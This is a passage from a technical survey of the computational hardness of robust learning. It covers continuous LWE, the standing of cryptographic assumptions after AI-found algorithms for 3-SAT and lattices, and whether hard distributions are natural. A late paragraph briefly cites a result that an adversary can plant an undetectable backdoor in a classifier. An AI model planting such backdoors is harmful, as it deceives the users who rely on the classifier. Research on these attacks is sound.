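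This attack therefore falls far short of solving the task. The smoothing that the SQ proof needed also blocks lattice reduction. The published algorithms also look for only one secret direction, while the task has many. This difference probably protects the task less than the smoothing does, since every secret direction provides its own short list of integers.

### Low-degree and sum-of-squares evidence

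The lower bounds against low-degree tests and sum-of-squares algorithms could show whether the difficulty is specific to statistical queries. Wein (2025) writes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that low-degree methods tend to include the best known tools for problems of this type, but cautions against overconfidence in hardness predictions based on them.

For the noise-free problem with values ±1, earlier papers proved that low-degree methods need about d² samples and that sum-of-squares methods need at least about d^(3/2). The lattice algorithm LLL needs only d + 1. Parity is also hard for both kinds of methods. So even when SQ, low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds agree, as they do for hidden directions, they do not prove that a problem is hard for every efficient algorithm.

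Samuel Hopkins had anticipated such exceptions in a 2018 conjecture about distinguishing pure noise from data with a planted structure. He conjectured that, roughly, if polynomials of degree slightly above log n cannot distinguish the two, and the planted structure is sufficiently symmetric, then no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them after a fixed amount of random noise is applied to the planted data. Gaussian elimination and LLL do not contradict the conjecture, because both fail under such noise.

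Two recent papers disproved the conjecture. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a stronger version, which predicts longer running times when higher-degree polynomials fail. The paper constructs random graphs that polynomials of degree up to a power of n cannot distinguish from pure noise, but a noise-tolerant algorithm can distinguish them in time n^(O(log n)). *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version with a test that runs in time O(n²), which is linear in the size of the graph.

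Mao gives every vertex a hidden point with about log n binary coordinates. Whether two vertices are connected depends on low-degree polynomials modulo 2 in the coordinates of their points. Any set of up to about (log n)² edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree tests cannot distinguish this planted graph from a random one. The new test picks a few anchor vertices, records each other vertex's connections to them as a column of bits, and extends every column with products of its entries. In the planted graph, these products are still polynomials of fairly low degree in the hidden coordinates, so the extended columns lie in a space of small dimension. In a random graph, the extended columns are almost always linearly independent, so Gaussian elimination can distinguish the two graphs. The test still works if noise replaces a small enough constant fraction of the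 edges, because enough columns remain intact.

This counterexample also uses linear algebra over a finite field, as Bubeck and colleagues would have expected, but it tolerates noise. Mao extends it to Gaussian data, so neither noise nor real-valued data guarantees hardness. Both refutations rely on a planted algebraic code designed to be recognisable, and nobody has found anything similar in the hidden-direction task.

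Even if the conjecture were true, it would not have settled whether that task is hard. For hidden directions, the appropriate noise has the same form as the task's smoothing, but with a fixed constant in place of 1/m, which shrinks as d grows. Noise of constant size would fill the gaps between the layers, and the robust classifier would no longer exist. Supporting the task's hardness requires evidence at a noise level that tends to zero but is still much larger than what LLL tolerates.

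### Continuous LWE

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, provide such evidence for a closely related distribution. Their problem is a version of learning with errors (LWE) with real numbers. Each sample consists of a standard Gaussian vector a in d dimensions and the number

b = λ(a·w) + e (mod 1),

where w is a secret unit vector, λ is a known number and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The task is to tell such samples from ones in which b is uniformly random between 0 and 1.

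Keeping only the samples with b close to 0 produces a hidden-direction distribution. For those samples, λ(a·w) is close to an integer, so the vectors a lie in parallel layers that are 1/λ apart and about β/λ thick. With λ = 4 and β = 0.01, the layers are 0.25 apart and about 0.0025 thick. Anyone can filter the samples this way, so telling data with slightly thicker layers from a plain Gaussian is at least as hard as continuous LWE.

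Bruna and colleagues prove that if λ is at least of order √d and β is at least 1 over a polynomial in d, an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating standard lattice problems in the worst case. If β is zero or exponentially small, LLL solves continuous LWE in polynomial time. They also prove an SQ lower bound for the layered data. This bound does not follow from the lattice result, because a statistical query may be a function that no efficient algorithm can compute.

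*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a simpler and stronger argument that starts from ordinary LWE. The reduction divides the random vector and the noisy inner product in each LWE sample by q, so that the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and adds a little Gaussian noise to make them continuous. It then adds a random integer to each coordinate, chosen so that the coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution. Because the secret consists of integers, this changes the inner product by an integer, which disappears modulo 1. Finally, the reduction rescales the secret to length 1 and applies a random rotation.

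The number λ is roughly proportional to the length of the LWE secret, so short secrets give widely spaced layers. If LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, continuous LWE is hard for λ = d^c with any constant c > 0. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, as cryptographers believe, continuous LWE is hard even for λ slightly above √(log d). Gupte and colleagues also reduce continuous LWE to LWE when the secret comes from a discrete set, so the two problems are nearly equivalent.

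These results are close to the best possible. The variance of equally spaced layers differs slightly from a Gaussian's, by order e^(−O(λ²)), so an algorithm with e^(O(λ²)) samples can find the secret direction from the covariance matrix. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that if LWE is as hard as believed, no algorithm can have an exponent much smaller than λ².

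Continuous LWE has since provided cryptographic evidence of hardness for other learning problems where the earlier evidence was SQ bounds. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists learning a halfspace when some labels are wrong among the applications of continuous LWE, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses it to prove a bound for halfspaces through the origin.

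### Whether this covers the robust-learning task

Bruna and colleagues present their result as an answer to the question that Bubeck and colleagues left open, but it answers the question for a variant of the task. The layers in continuous LWE are equally spaced, while those in the original task are centred on the roots of Hermite polynomials. Both sets of layers have comparable density and thickness. The Hermite layers are of order 1/√m apart and 1/m thick, which corresponds to λ of order √m and β of order 1/√m. Since m is a power of d, equally spaced layers with these values are hard if LWE is hard.

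The reduction does not extend to Hermite roots because it gets its layers from arithmetic modulo 1, which always produces equal spacing. In 2022 Gupte and colleagues called proving hardness for the Hermite distribution against all algorithms a "tantalizing open problem", and no such proof seems to have appeared since. The Hermite layers may well be harder to detect, because they match many Gaussian moments exactly and so have no deviation in variance for an algorithm to find, but no one has proved this.

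Gupte and colleagues consider it a real possibility that SQ bounds overstate the difficulty. For mixtures of g Gaussians, the bound from Hermite roots is d^(Ω(g)), but the true running time might be closer to a polynomial in d times 2^(g²). When g = √(log₂ d), that running time would be polynomial in d, even though the SQ bound grows faster than any polynomial. This would make little difference to the robust-learning task, because the number of layers along each direction is a power of d, which makes 2^(g²) exponential in a power of d as well.

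The equally spaced layers can also replace the Hermite ones. Class 0 consists of the continuous LWE samples with b near 0, and class 1 of those with b near 1/2, so the layers of one class lie halfway between those of the other. If b were uniformly random, both classes would be plain Gaussians and no classifier could beat guessing. An efficient learner that beat guessing on the continuous LWE samples would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve continuous LWE. As before, adding a coordinate that encodes the label makes ordinary learning easy.

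Bruna and colleagues show that hardness carries over to k secret directions at right angles to each other, as long as the number of remaining dimensions is at least some power of d. The proof replaces Gaussian directions with layered ones, one at a time. If an algorithm can distinguish k layered directions from none, it can also distinguish the distributions before and after at least one of these replacements, with at least 1/k of its total advantage. Losing a factor of k is much less than losing the factor of m^(O(k)) in the SQ proof, so k can be as large as d/2. The same argument works for the two-class task.

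A classifier that knows the directions can again take a vote. An adversary has to flip about half of the k votes by moving each value about 1/(4λ), which requires a total change of about

√(k/2)/(4λ).

With k = d/2 and λ = d^c, this budget is of order d^(1/2 − c). In a million dimensions with c = 0.1, it is about 31, compared with about 3.6 in the SQ theorem, ignoring constants. If LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, then no efficient algorithm can learn robustly with hidden directions, and this holds at a larger budget than the SQ proof covers.

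## What the cryptographic assumptions are and how they stand

The hidden-direction result extends to every efficient algorithm if the statistical-query bound is replaced with the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, but that assumption is an unproven conjecture. Most other results that cover all efficient learners also depend on unproven conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems disproved several long-standing conjectures about which computational problems are hard, which raises the question of how far to trust the rest.

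### Which result needs which assumption

The stronger an assumption is, the easier it is to refute. Quadratic residuosity is at least as strong as the assumption that factoring is hard, because anyone who can factor N can recognise squares modulo N. Learning parity with noise (LPN) at a noise rate near 1/√n is a stronger assumption than LPN at a constant rate, because an algorithm for the constant rate also solves the low-noise problem once noise is added to the examples. LPN with preprocessing is stronger than ordinary LPN at the same noise rate, because it also covers opponents who are given advice about the code in advance. Each of these assumptions, like the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), implies that one-way functions exist, which in turn implies that P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to derive the hardness of LPN or LWE from that of factoring, or the reverse, so one could fail while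 the others hold.

The table runs roughly from stronger to weaker assumptions.

| Assumption | Results that need it |
|---|---|
| Quadratic residuosity is hard | The Blum-Blum-Shub task |
| LPN is hard at noise rates near 1/√n | Codewords with planted sparse checks |
| LWE is hard | The lattice version of that task; hidden directions with equally spaced layers |
| LPN with preprocessing is hard at a constant noise rate | Random codewords with no efficient robust classifier |
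| One-way permutations exist | A task with no efficient robust classifier whose data a computer can generate |
| One-way functions exist | The pseudorandom-function task |
| Some class of functions is hard to learn | The repeated-bits task of Gourdeau and colleagues |
| None | The statistical-query bound; tasks based on average-case hard functions; lower bounds on network size |

If an assumption fails, the proof that relies on it no longer applies, but the task may still be hard. The exception is the assumption that one-way functions exist. If they don't, the converse theorem of Degwekar and colleagues rules out every hard task of the kind they study whose data a computer can generate. But the pseudorandom-function task requires only that some one-way function exists, so it would still be hard if someone found a fast factoring algorithm, provided LPN or LWE stayed hard.

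### Factoring

Quadratic residuosity is the most vulnerable of these assumptions. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, so the hardness proof for the Blum-Blum-Shub task doesn't apply to a learner with a large enough quantum computer.

For ordinary computers, the assumption is about how the time needed to factor a number grows with its length. By the standard estimate, the number field sieve, the usual method for large numbers, takes about 2¹¹⁷ steps for a 2,048-bit number and 2¹⁵⁶ for a 4,096-bit number, or roughly 800 billion times as many. An algorithm with a cubic running time would need only eight times as many steps for the longer number. Factoring one record-sized number, or breaking one signature scheme, therefore refutes the assumption only if the method runs in polynomial time.

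On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no system and published no methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics and are not affected. These standards are meant to replace older public-key systems, most of which rely on factoring or discrete logarithms, so factoring could be among the affected problems. But the companies did not confirm this, and a weakness could fall far short of a polynomial-time algorithm.

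A fast factoring algorithm would have a limited effect on the theory of robust learning, because the pseudorandom-function task already gives a stronger result from a weaker assumption. It would more seriously affect Kearns and Valiant's proof that even constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, which assumes that factoring or a related problem is hard.

### Noisy codes

LPN can be solved in less than exponential time. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes a method by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that takes time 2^Θ(n/log n) for an n-bit secret and uses about as many examples. For a 1,000-bit secret, the exponent is around 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The method was published in full in 2003, and cryptographers still rely on LPN because this running time is far from polynomial.

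The worst-case evidence for LPN is thin. Aggarwal and colleagues review earlier reductions from the nearest codeword problem, in which the code can be as difficult as possible. If that problem is hard at a noise rate of order (log n)²/n, then LPN is hard on average at a noise rate just below 1/2. For n equal to a million, ignoring constants, this means that hardness at a noise rate of about 0.02% in the nearest codeword problem implies hardness near 50% in LPN. The codeword task needs LPN to be hard at about 0.1%, which does not follow from hardness at 50% because less noise makes the problem easier. The hardness of LWE is only partial support, since with suitable noise it implies the hardness of a version of LPN over large fields in which nearly every equation is wrong.

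Some cryptographic constructions assume that LPN is hard at a noise rate of order (log n)²/n, where the advice algorithm of Bogdanov and colleagues works. Computing the advice takes too long for the algorithm to break these constructions outright, but the algorithm could become a threat if the same code stayed in use for many years. Both codeword tasks use a higher noise rate, so the algorithm doesn't affect them.

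### Lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic released new quantum algorithms for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes the main result as a quasi-polynomial attack on certain structured versions of LWE, in which the matrix has an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of components, each of degree n, the attack takes time n^O(log n).

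This running time grows faster than any polynomial. At n = 2²⁰, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁴⁰⁰ and n⁵ is 2¹⁰⁰. The result therefore contradicts the belief that quantum attacks on these structured problems take exponential time, but not the weaker claim that they take more than polynomial time. It also has no practical effect so far. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gives an advantage only at extremely large degrees, while the standardised schemes use degrees between 256 and 1,024. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standardised versions.

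The robust-learning tasks use ordinary LWE, whose matrices have no such pattern. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, since a capable AI system apparently looked for attacks and found none.

A quantum attack could also go through the dihedral coset problem, because Regev showed that suitable quantum algorithms for it would solve some standard lattice problems. Bernstein (2026) reported in August that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry appeared to have a computer-checked proof that one such algorithm, by Simon, takes at least 2^(n/9) operations once its chance of success is taken into account. That algorithm therefore does not threaten LWE.

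### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn). OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026.

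Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The algorithm also counts the solutions and works for conditions of any fixed length. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

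The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is n/2 when n = 2²⁵⁶ and reaches about n/50 only when n has more than a million binary digits. The real constants are worse. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it offers no speed-up on any input that a computer could store.

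The new algorithm does not rule out one-way functions, because it is far from polynomial and because translating other problems into 3-SAT makes them larger. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes a function g on n-bit inputs. To invert g, one can write the conditions on its gates as a 3-SAT formula with about n + s variables. If n is 1,000 and s is a million, the formula has about a million variables, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of g is much faster than running the new algorithm. The refutation does rule out a function with a circuit of size proportional to n that takes 2^(cn) steps to invert. According to Fortnow, solving every problem in NP in subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in 2^(n^o(1)) time, far faster than the new one.

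The refutation of ETH has some effect on structured lattices. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks that use it, and *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) studies algorithms of this speed for lattice schemes from NIST's competition. A subexponential algorithm does not refute an assumption that excludes only polynomial-time algorithms. Within robust learning, the refutation mainly affects the lower bounds for learners that must output a halfspace.

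### How far to lower confidence in the other assumptions

Two other well-known conjectures were refuted in the same month. Bill Gasarch discusses them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which includes notes from two years earlier on why he believed them. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n integers. A simple algorithm takes order n² steps, and the conjecture was that no algorithm has a smaller exponent. Anthropic found one that takes order n^1.9992 steps. The other concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, for which Anthropic lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. A fourth conjecture that Gasarch favoured turned out to be true. This was the unique games conjecture, which states that certain approximation problems are NP-hard.

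The main evidence for the three refuted conjectures was that many capable people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Much of the confidence that factoring, LPN and LWE are hard has the same basis, so the refutations should lower that confidence too. The worst-case reductions for LWE only partly help, because the belief that the underlying lattice problems are hard also comes largely from failed attempts to solve them.

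However, the refuted conjectures were specific claims about how fast running times must grow. Those for 3SUM and shortest paths ruled out any smaller exponent, and ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n. For a list of a billion integers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constants. The robust-learning theorems would still apply after much larger improvements in algorithms. For LPN with a million-bit secret and a noise rate of 1/1,000, the attack that guesses n correct equations needs about e¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Dividing this exponent by the factor from the ETH refutation, √log n / log log n, would barely change it, because the factor is about 1 at this size. A polynomial-time algorithm would have to reduce the exponent to a small multiple of 14, the natural logarithm of a million.

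October's results therefore give strong reason to doubt claims about exact exponents, such as the assumption that LWE takes nearly exponential time, which Gupte and colleagues use for their most widely spaced hidden layers. They are weaker evidence that LPN or LWE can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption that one-way functions exist is safer still, since refuting it would require efficient attacks on every candidate, including those based on codes and lattices. We can't assign reliable probabilities to any of this, because AI systems able to find such algorithms are new and have had little time to work on these problems.

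Some theorists have responded to the refutations by looking for lower bounds that need no assumption. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make such bounds more important and studies circuits with a fixed number of layers. Bounds for such circuits, like statistical-query bounds, cover only some algorithms.

### Whether P ≠ NP could be enough

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote about it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 open problems did not bring a proof closer.

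All the cryptographic assumptions in the table require P ≠ NP, but they may be false even if P ≠ NP, so it would be useful to derive the hardness of learning directly from P ≠ NP. Servedio explains that assumptions like P ≠ NP have mostly given hardness results for learners that must output a particular type of formula. For learners that may output any classifier, hardness proofs have needed average-case or cryptographic assumptions.

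*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* proves a result for unrestricted learners by also limiting the number of examples. Its class contains one function for every 3-SAT formula φ. The function takes a formula and a position i as input. If the formula is φ, it outputs the i-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment. Otherwise it outputs 0.

A single example that contains φ is enough for a learner with unlimited time, which can solve φ by exhaustive search. With a number of examples proportional to n, an efficient learner sees most of the encoded bits and can decode the assignment. But an efficient learner that needed only a few examples could be used to solve 3-SAT:

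1. Given a formula φ, choose s random positions as training inputs.
2. Run the learner on each of the 2ˢ possible ways to label them.
3. Decode each resulting classifier's answers into an assignment, and check whether it satisfies φ.

If φ has a solution, one of the labellings is correct, and the classifier learned from it gives enough correct bits to recover the solution. Trying every labelling of s examples takes 2^s runs, which is about a million for s = 20 and polynomial in n for s of order log n. So no polynomial-time learner can succeed with order log n examples unless NP equals RP, a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

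The paper also gives a sharper result, that learning takes exponential time even from δn examples, for some constant δ > 0. That result assumed a randomised version of ETH, which has since been refuted. An extension to larger gaps assumed that some problems solvable in T steps by a nondeterministic machine take an ordinary machine 2^Ω(T) time. This is also false, because the refutation of ETH gives a faster simulation of nondeterministic machines. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the assumption that, for some c < 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). If this also holds for randomised algorithms, the paper's general theorem still implies that learning from roughly n^c examples takes more than polynomial time.

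The result carries over to robust learning, although neither paper makes the connection. The repeated-bits construction by Gourdeau and colleagues creates a new task from an existing class, and turns a robust learner for that task into an ordinary learner for the original class without using more examples. For the 3-SAT class, this gives a task where ordinary learning is trivial, but efficient robust learning from order log n examples is impossible unless RP = NP. This hardness is weaker than in the cryptographic tasks, where no polynomial number of examples is enough, because a number of examples proportional to n makes efficient robust learning possible again.

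The 3-SAT construction's reduction works only for learners with few examples, and this limitation lets it avoid a known obstacle. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that if one of several standard types of reduction could prove from RP ≠ NP that learning is hard for any polynomial number of examples, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists expect all its levels to be different. The converse theorem adds a further obstacle for robust learning in the strict sense of Degwekar and colleagues, with data that a computer can generate. A proof from P ≠ NP alone that such learning is hard would also show that P ≠ NP implies the existence of one-way functions.

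## How artificial the hard distributions are

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some tasks have efficient robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can learn. But image recognition may not resemble any of these tasks. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important question for their thesis is whether learning is also hard for natural distributions. They add that this question is hard even to state, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

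The table compares the main constructions. "Clean" inputs are those that nobody has changed. The last column shows whether an efficient learner can produce new clean examples after seeing some.

| Task | Why clean inputs are easy | Why robust learning is hard | Change that defeats efficient learners | Change that the best known efficient classifier survives | Can a learner generate clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
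| Hidden directions | Label coordinate | Hidden subspace (statistical queries only) | ρ in one coordinate | Up to order log^(1/2−η) d, for inputs of length about √d | Not with statistical queries |
| Hidden directions, equally spaced layers | Label coordinate | LWE | ρ in one coordinate | Order d^(1/2−c) | No known way |
| Blum-Blum-Shub | Label coordinate | Quadratic residuosity | One bit | A constant number of bits, or m/8 of m bits with an error-correcting code | Yes, if it knows N |
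| Pseudorandom function | Label coordinate | One-way functions | One bit | m/8 of m bits | No |
| Repeated bits | Label coordinate | Any class that is hard to learn | One bit | k bits, about one in every 2n | Depends on the class |
| Codewords with planted checks | Linear algebra | LPN | About √n/3 random flips | √n of 8n bits | Yes |
| Lattice vectors | Linear algebra | LWE | Gaussian noise with standard deviation q/n² in each coordinate | q/4m in each coordinate | Yes |
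| Nakkiran's paired coordinates | Gaps within n pairs of coordinates | An average-case hard function | ε in 2n coordinates | None at budget ε | No |

### Ordinary hardness with the answer attached

In the first five tasks, all the ordinary accuracy comes from the label coordinate. Without it, the hidden-direction and pseudorandom-function tasks are hard to learn even on clean inputs. A sceptic can therefore object that these theorems concern problems that were already hard, with the answer attached to every input and an adversary who can remove it. The repeated-bits construction supports this objection because it works with any class that is hard to learn.

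The codeword and lattice tasks avoid the objection, because a learner can classify their clean inputs perfectly without a label coordinate. Degwekar and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of learning a distribution from the difficulty of classifying robustly. They consider these tasks more natural than their others, because researchers already had other reasons to study how to tell noisy codewords from random strings, but they concede that naturalness is "obviously a subjective notion".

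One could also reply that real data contain something like a label coordinate. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for one in CIFAR-10. They computed the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained ordinary networks on subsets of these components.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variance | Ordinary test accuracy |
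|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

Guessing would give 10%. Directions in which images barely differ therefore contain a lot of information about the class.

Most of these directions, however, are less fragile than a label coordinate. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the part of an image that holds 2% of the total variance has a typical length of about 2. Prach and Lampert's budget is a Euclidean change of 0.14, which is far too small to erase that part, though it may still be enough to change a classifier's answer. An adversary could remove most of the content of only the last 1,024 components, which have a typical length of about 0.2.

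Prach and Lampert then combined components 1–16 with components 513–3,072. Networks reached 86% ordinary accuracy on these images but only 35% robust accuracy. This resembles a label-coordinate task, but it is not evidence of computational hardness, because the experiment removed components 17–512, which may contain most of what a robust classifier needs. A much more robust classifier may not exist for the remaining components.

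### Random noise

Another weakness of the codeword and lattice tasks is that random noise is enough to defeat every efficient learner. In a codeword task large enough to resist known attacks, about 375 random flips among ten million bits reduce these learners to guessing. Image classifiers behave differently. Nakkiran points out that in practice it is easy to train classifiers to withstand small random changes, but harder to train them to withstand changes chosen by an adversary.

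The label-coordinate tasks reproduce this pattern fairly well. In 10,000 dimensions, a random change of Euclidean length ρ moves the label coordinate by only about ρ/100, while an adversary can concentrate the whole change there. Noise that moves every coordinate by up to ε can still obscure a single label coordinate. Nakkiran's paired coordinates avoid this problem by spreading the label over n pairs, so a simple classifier almost never fails under random noise. These coordinates also all have the same distribution, roughly like pixels.

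The drawback is that no efficient robust classifier exists, because it would have to compute an average-case hard function g. Nakkiran calls such a distribution "unlikely to appear in Nature". Replacing g with a pseudorandom function Fₖ would remove this drawback, although Nakkiran's paper does not discuss this option. A classifier with the key could read z from the other n pairs, which the adversary cannot disguise, and compute Fₖ(z) quickly. A learner without the key would have to predict a pseudorandom function once the adversary had closed the gaps. But the sceptic's objection applies again, because without the gaps even clean inputs would be hard to classify.

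A composite task can meet both objections, though none of these papers describes it. It adds n pairs of coordinates to the lattice task, with a gap of q/2m in each pair for class 1 and no gap for class 0.

- A classifier that reads the gaps withstands random noise.
- Without the gaps, linear algebra still classifies clean vectors.
- A classifier with the trapdoor can ignore the pairs and is robust to changes of up to q/4m per coordinate.
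- An adversary that closes the gaps and adds noise to the lattice vector defeats every efficient learner, if LWE is hard.

However, this task just combines two constructions. One provides resistance to random noise, and the other provides clean accuracy without a label signal. In every task in the table, any easily learned signal that withstands random noise is a separate label that a robust classifier cannot rely on.

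### Who hides the secret

The designer of these tasks usually draws the secret (a subspace, a key or a set of sparse checks) at random. For natural data, that draw would have to represent what a learner does not know about the world.

The codeword task doesn't need much design to be hard. As far as anyone knows, a completely random code is already hard to decode, and Degwekar and colleagues use one for a task with no efficient robust classifier. Design is needed to make an efficient robust classifier possible but hard to learn, because someone has to plant the sparse checks and keep them hidden. A natural task that was hard in the same way would need to contain structure that allows efficient robust classification but is hard to find.

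Natural data contain many regularities that involve only a few coordinates, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar colours. These are easy to find because a learner can guess that related pixels lie close together. By contrast, a planted check in a secure codeword task connects about 375 positions scattered at random among ten million.

The codeword task also needs inputs much larger than typical test images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. At that size, the attack that looks for unusually sparse checks would quickly break the codeword task. The pseudorandom-function task works with smaller inputs, since a secure key and its error-correcting code can fit into a few thousand bits.

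Lange and colleagues recount that Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an adversary can plant a backdoor in a classifier, so that a tiny change to an input controls the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, the user cannot detect the backdoor. This is a practical reason to study deliberately hidden structure, but the result concerns sabotaged classifiers and does not show that honest training on natural data is hard.

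### What people's robustness implies

Bubeck et al. and Nakkiran both take people's ability to recognise slightly altered images as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. People also recognise most pictures in well under a second, so at least one such classifier is presumably efficient. Bubeck et al. add that people make errors, and cite altered images that mislead both people and networks.

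This is evidence against Worlds 1 and 2, in which no efficient robust classifier exists, but it is only weak evidence about how hard such a classifier is to learn. In the pseudorandom-function task, someone with the key can also classify robustly, but a learner who sees only labelled examples doesn't have the key. Evolution may have given human vision a similar advantage.

However, people can give a learner more help than some of the hardness proofs allow, because researchers can show them any altered image and ask what it is. In the proofs for the codeword and lattice tasks, the learner gets unlimited labelled examples but not a robust classifier's answers on inputs of its choice. With such answers, a learner could probably find the planted checks by flipping bits of a codeword until the answer changed, then testing which further flips changed it back. The pseudorandom-function task would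 stay hard, because the answers would reveal only the function's values at the chosen points.

People can also provide more detailed labels. Suppose an annotator of the hidden-direction task could report which cluster each example belongs to along the secret direction u₁. A learner could then average the examples in any cluster away from 0. Their components in all other directions would cancel out, so the average would point along u₁. The task is therefore hard only if the labels give no information beyond the class.

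### Attempts at less contrived examples

More detailed labels also help in a much simpler setting. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs made by adding standard Gaussian noise to one of k centres. The centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d, and each belongs to one of two classes. The paper proves that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network gives every hidden unit a weighted average of the centres. This network is accurate but not robust to changes of order √(d/k), while other networks of the same kind withstand changes of order √d.

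A linear rule that averages the centres is less robust than a rule that picks the nearest centre. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, and let the linear rule's weights be the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. The score is then 10,000 or −10,000 at each centre, and the weight vector has length 1,000, so a change of length 10 can bring the score to 0. The centres are 141 apart, so the nearest-centre rule tolerates changes of length up to about 70.

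In this case the failure is specific to the training method. Two examples from the same cluster are typically 141 apart and two from different clusters 200 apart, so a simple clustering algorithm can find the centres. Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that gradient descent itself finds a robust network if each example is labelled with its cluster. Bubeck and colleagues describe a similar case from Gilmer and colleagues, in which the task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The best networks of the time had adversarial examples near most points, although a classifier that compares an input's length with a threshold is robust.

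Prach and Lampert prove a hardness theorem that applies to every learner, but their task is hard because the learner has too little data. The class is a random function of d − 1 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one more tiny coordinate also reveals the class. For a learner with n examples, d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates are enough to keep its average robust accuracy below 51%. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and the function has about 4.2 million independent random values. The learner has seen at most 50,000 of them, and unlimited computing time would not reveal the rest.

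They also found signs of a data shortage in CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of training images raised the accuracy they could guarantee under attack by about 5 percentage points, while more computation on the same images helped much less. These experiments do not rule out a computational explanation, because an efficient learner may need far more examples than one with unlimited time. The 3-SAT class of functions is an extreme case, because a learner with unlimited time needs only one suitable example.

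Other recent work simplifies the function instead of the data. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, considers functions that depend on only log₂ N of N input bits, or 20 bits out of about a million. Vardi proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all these functions, or all decision trees with at most N leaves, if for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1 no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(n^β). This assumption could hold even if LWE had an algorithm as fast as OpenAI's for 3-SAT, because the exponent in that algorithm's running time grows as n · log log n / √log n, which is faster than n^β for every β below 1.

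Vardi's theorem concerns ordinary learning, but the repeated-bits construction turns it into a result about robust learning. For a budget of five flips, the robust classifier would take 20 majority votes over 11 bits each and look up the answer in a table with about a million entries. This classifier is much simpler than a pseudorandom function. But the theorem allows any distribution of inputs, so the data on which these functions are hard to learn may be as contrived as before. The repeated-bits construction also relies on a label coordinate again.

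Lange and colleagues can robustly learn many natural geometric classes on Gaussian inputs in little more time than ordinary learning takes. A natural hard example would therefore need less regular data, or classes with more complicated boundaries.

### What a convincing example would need

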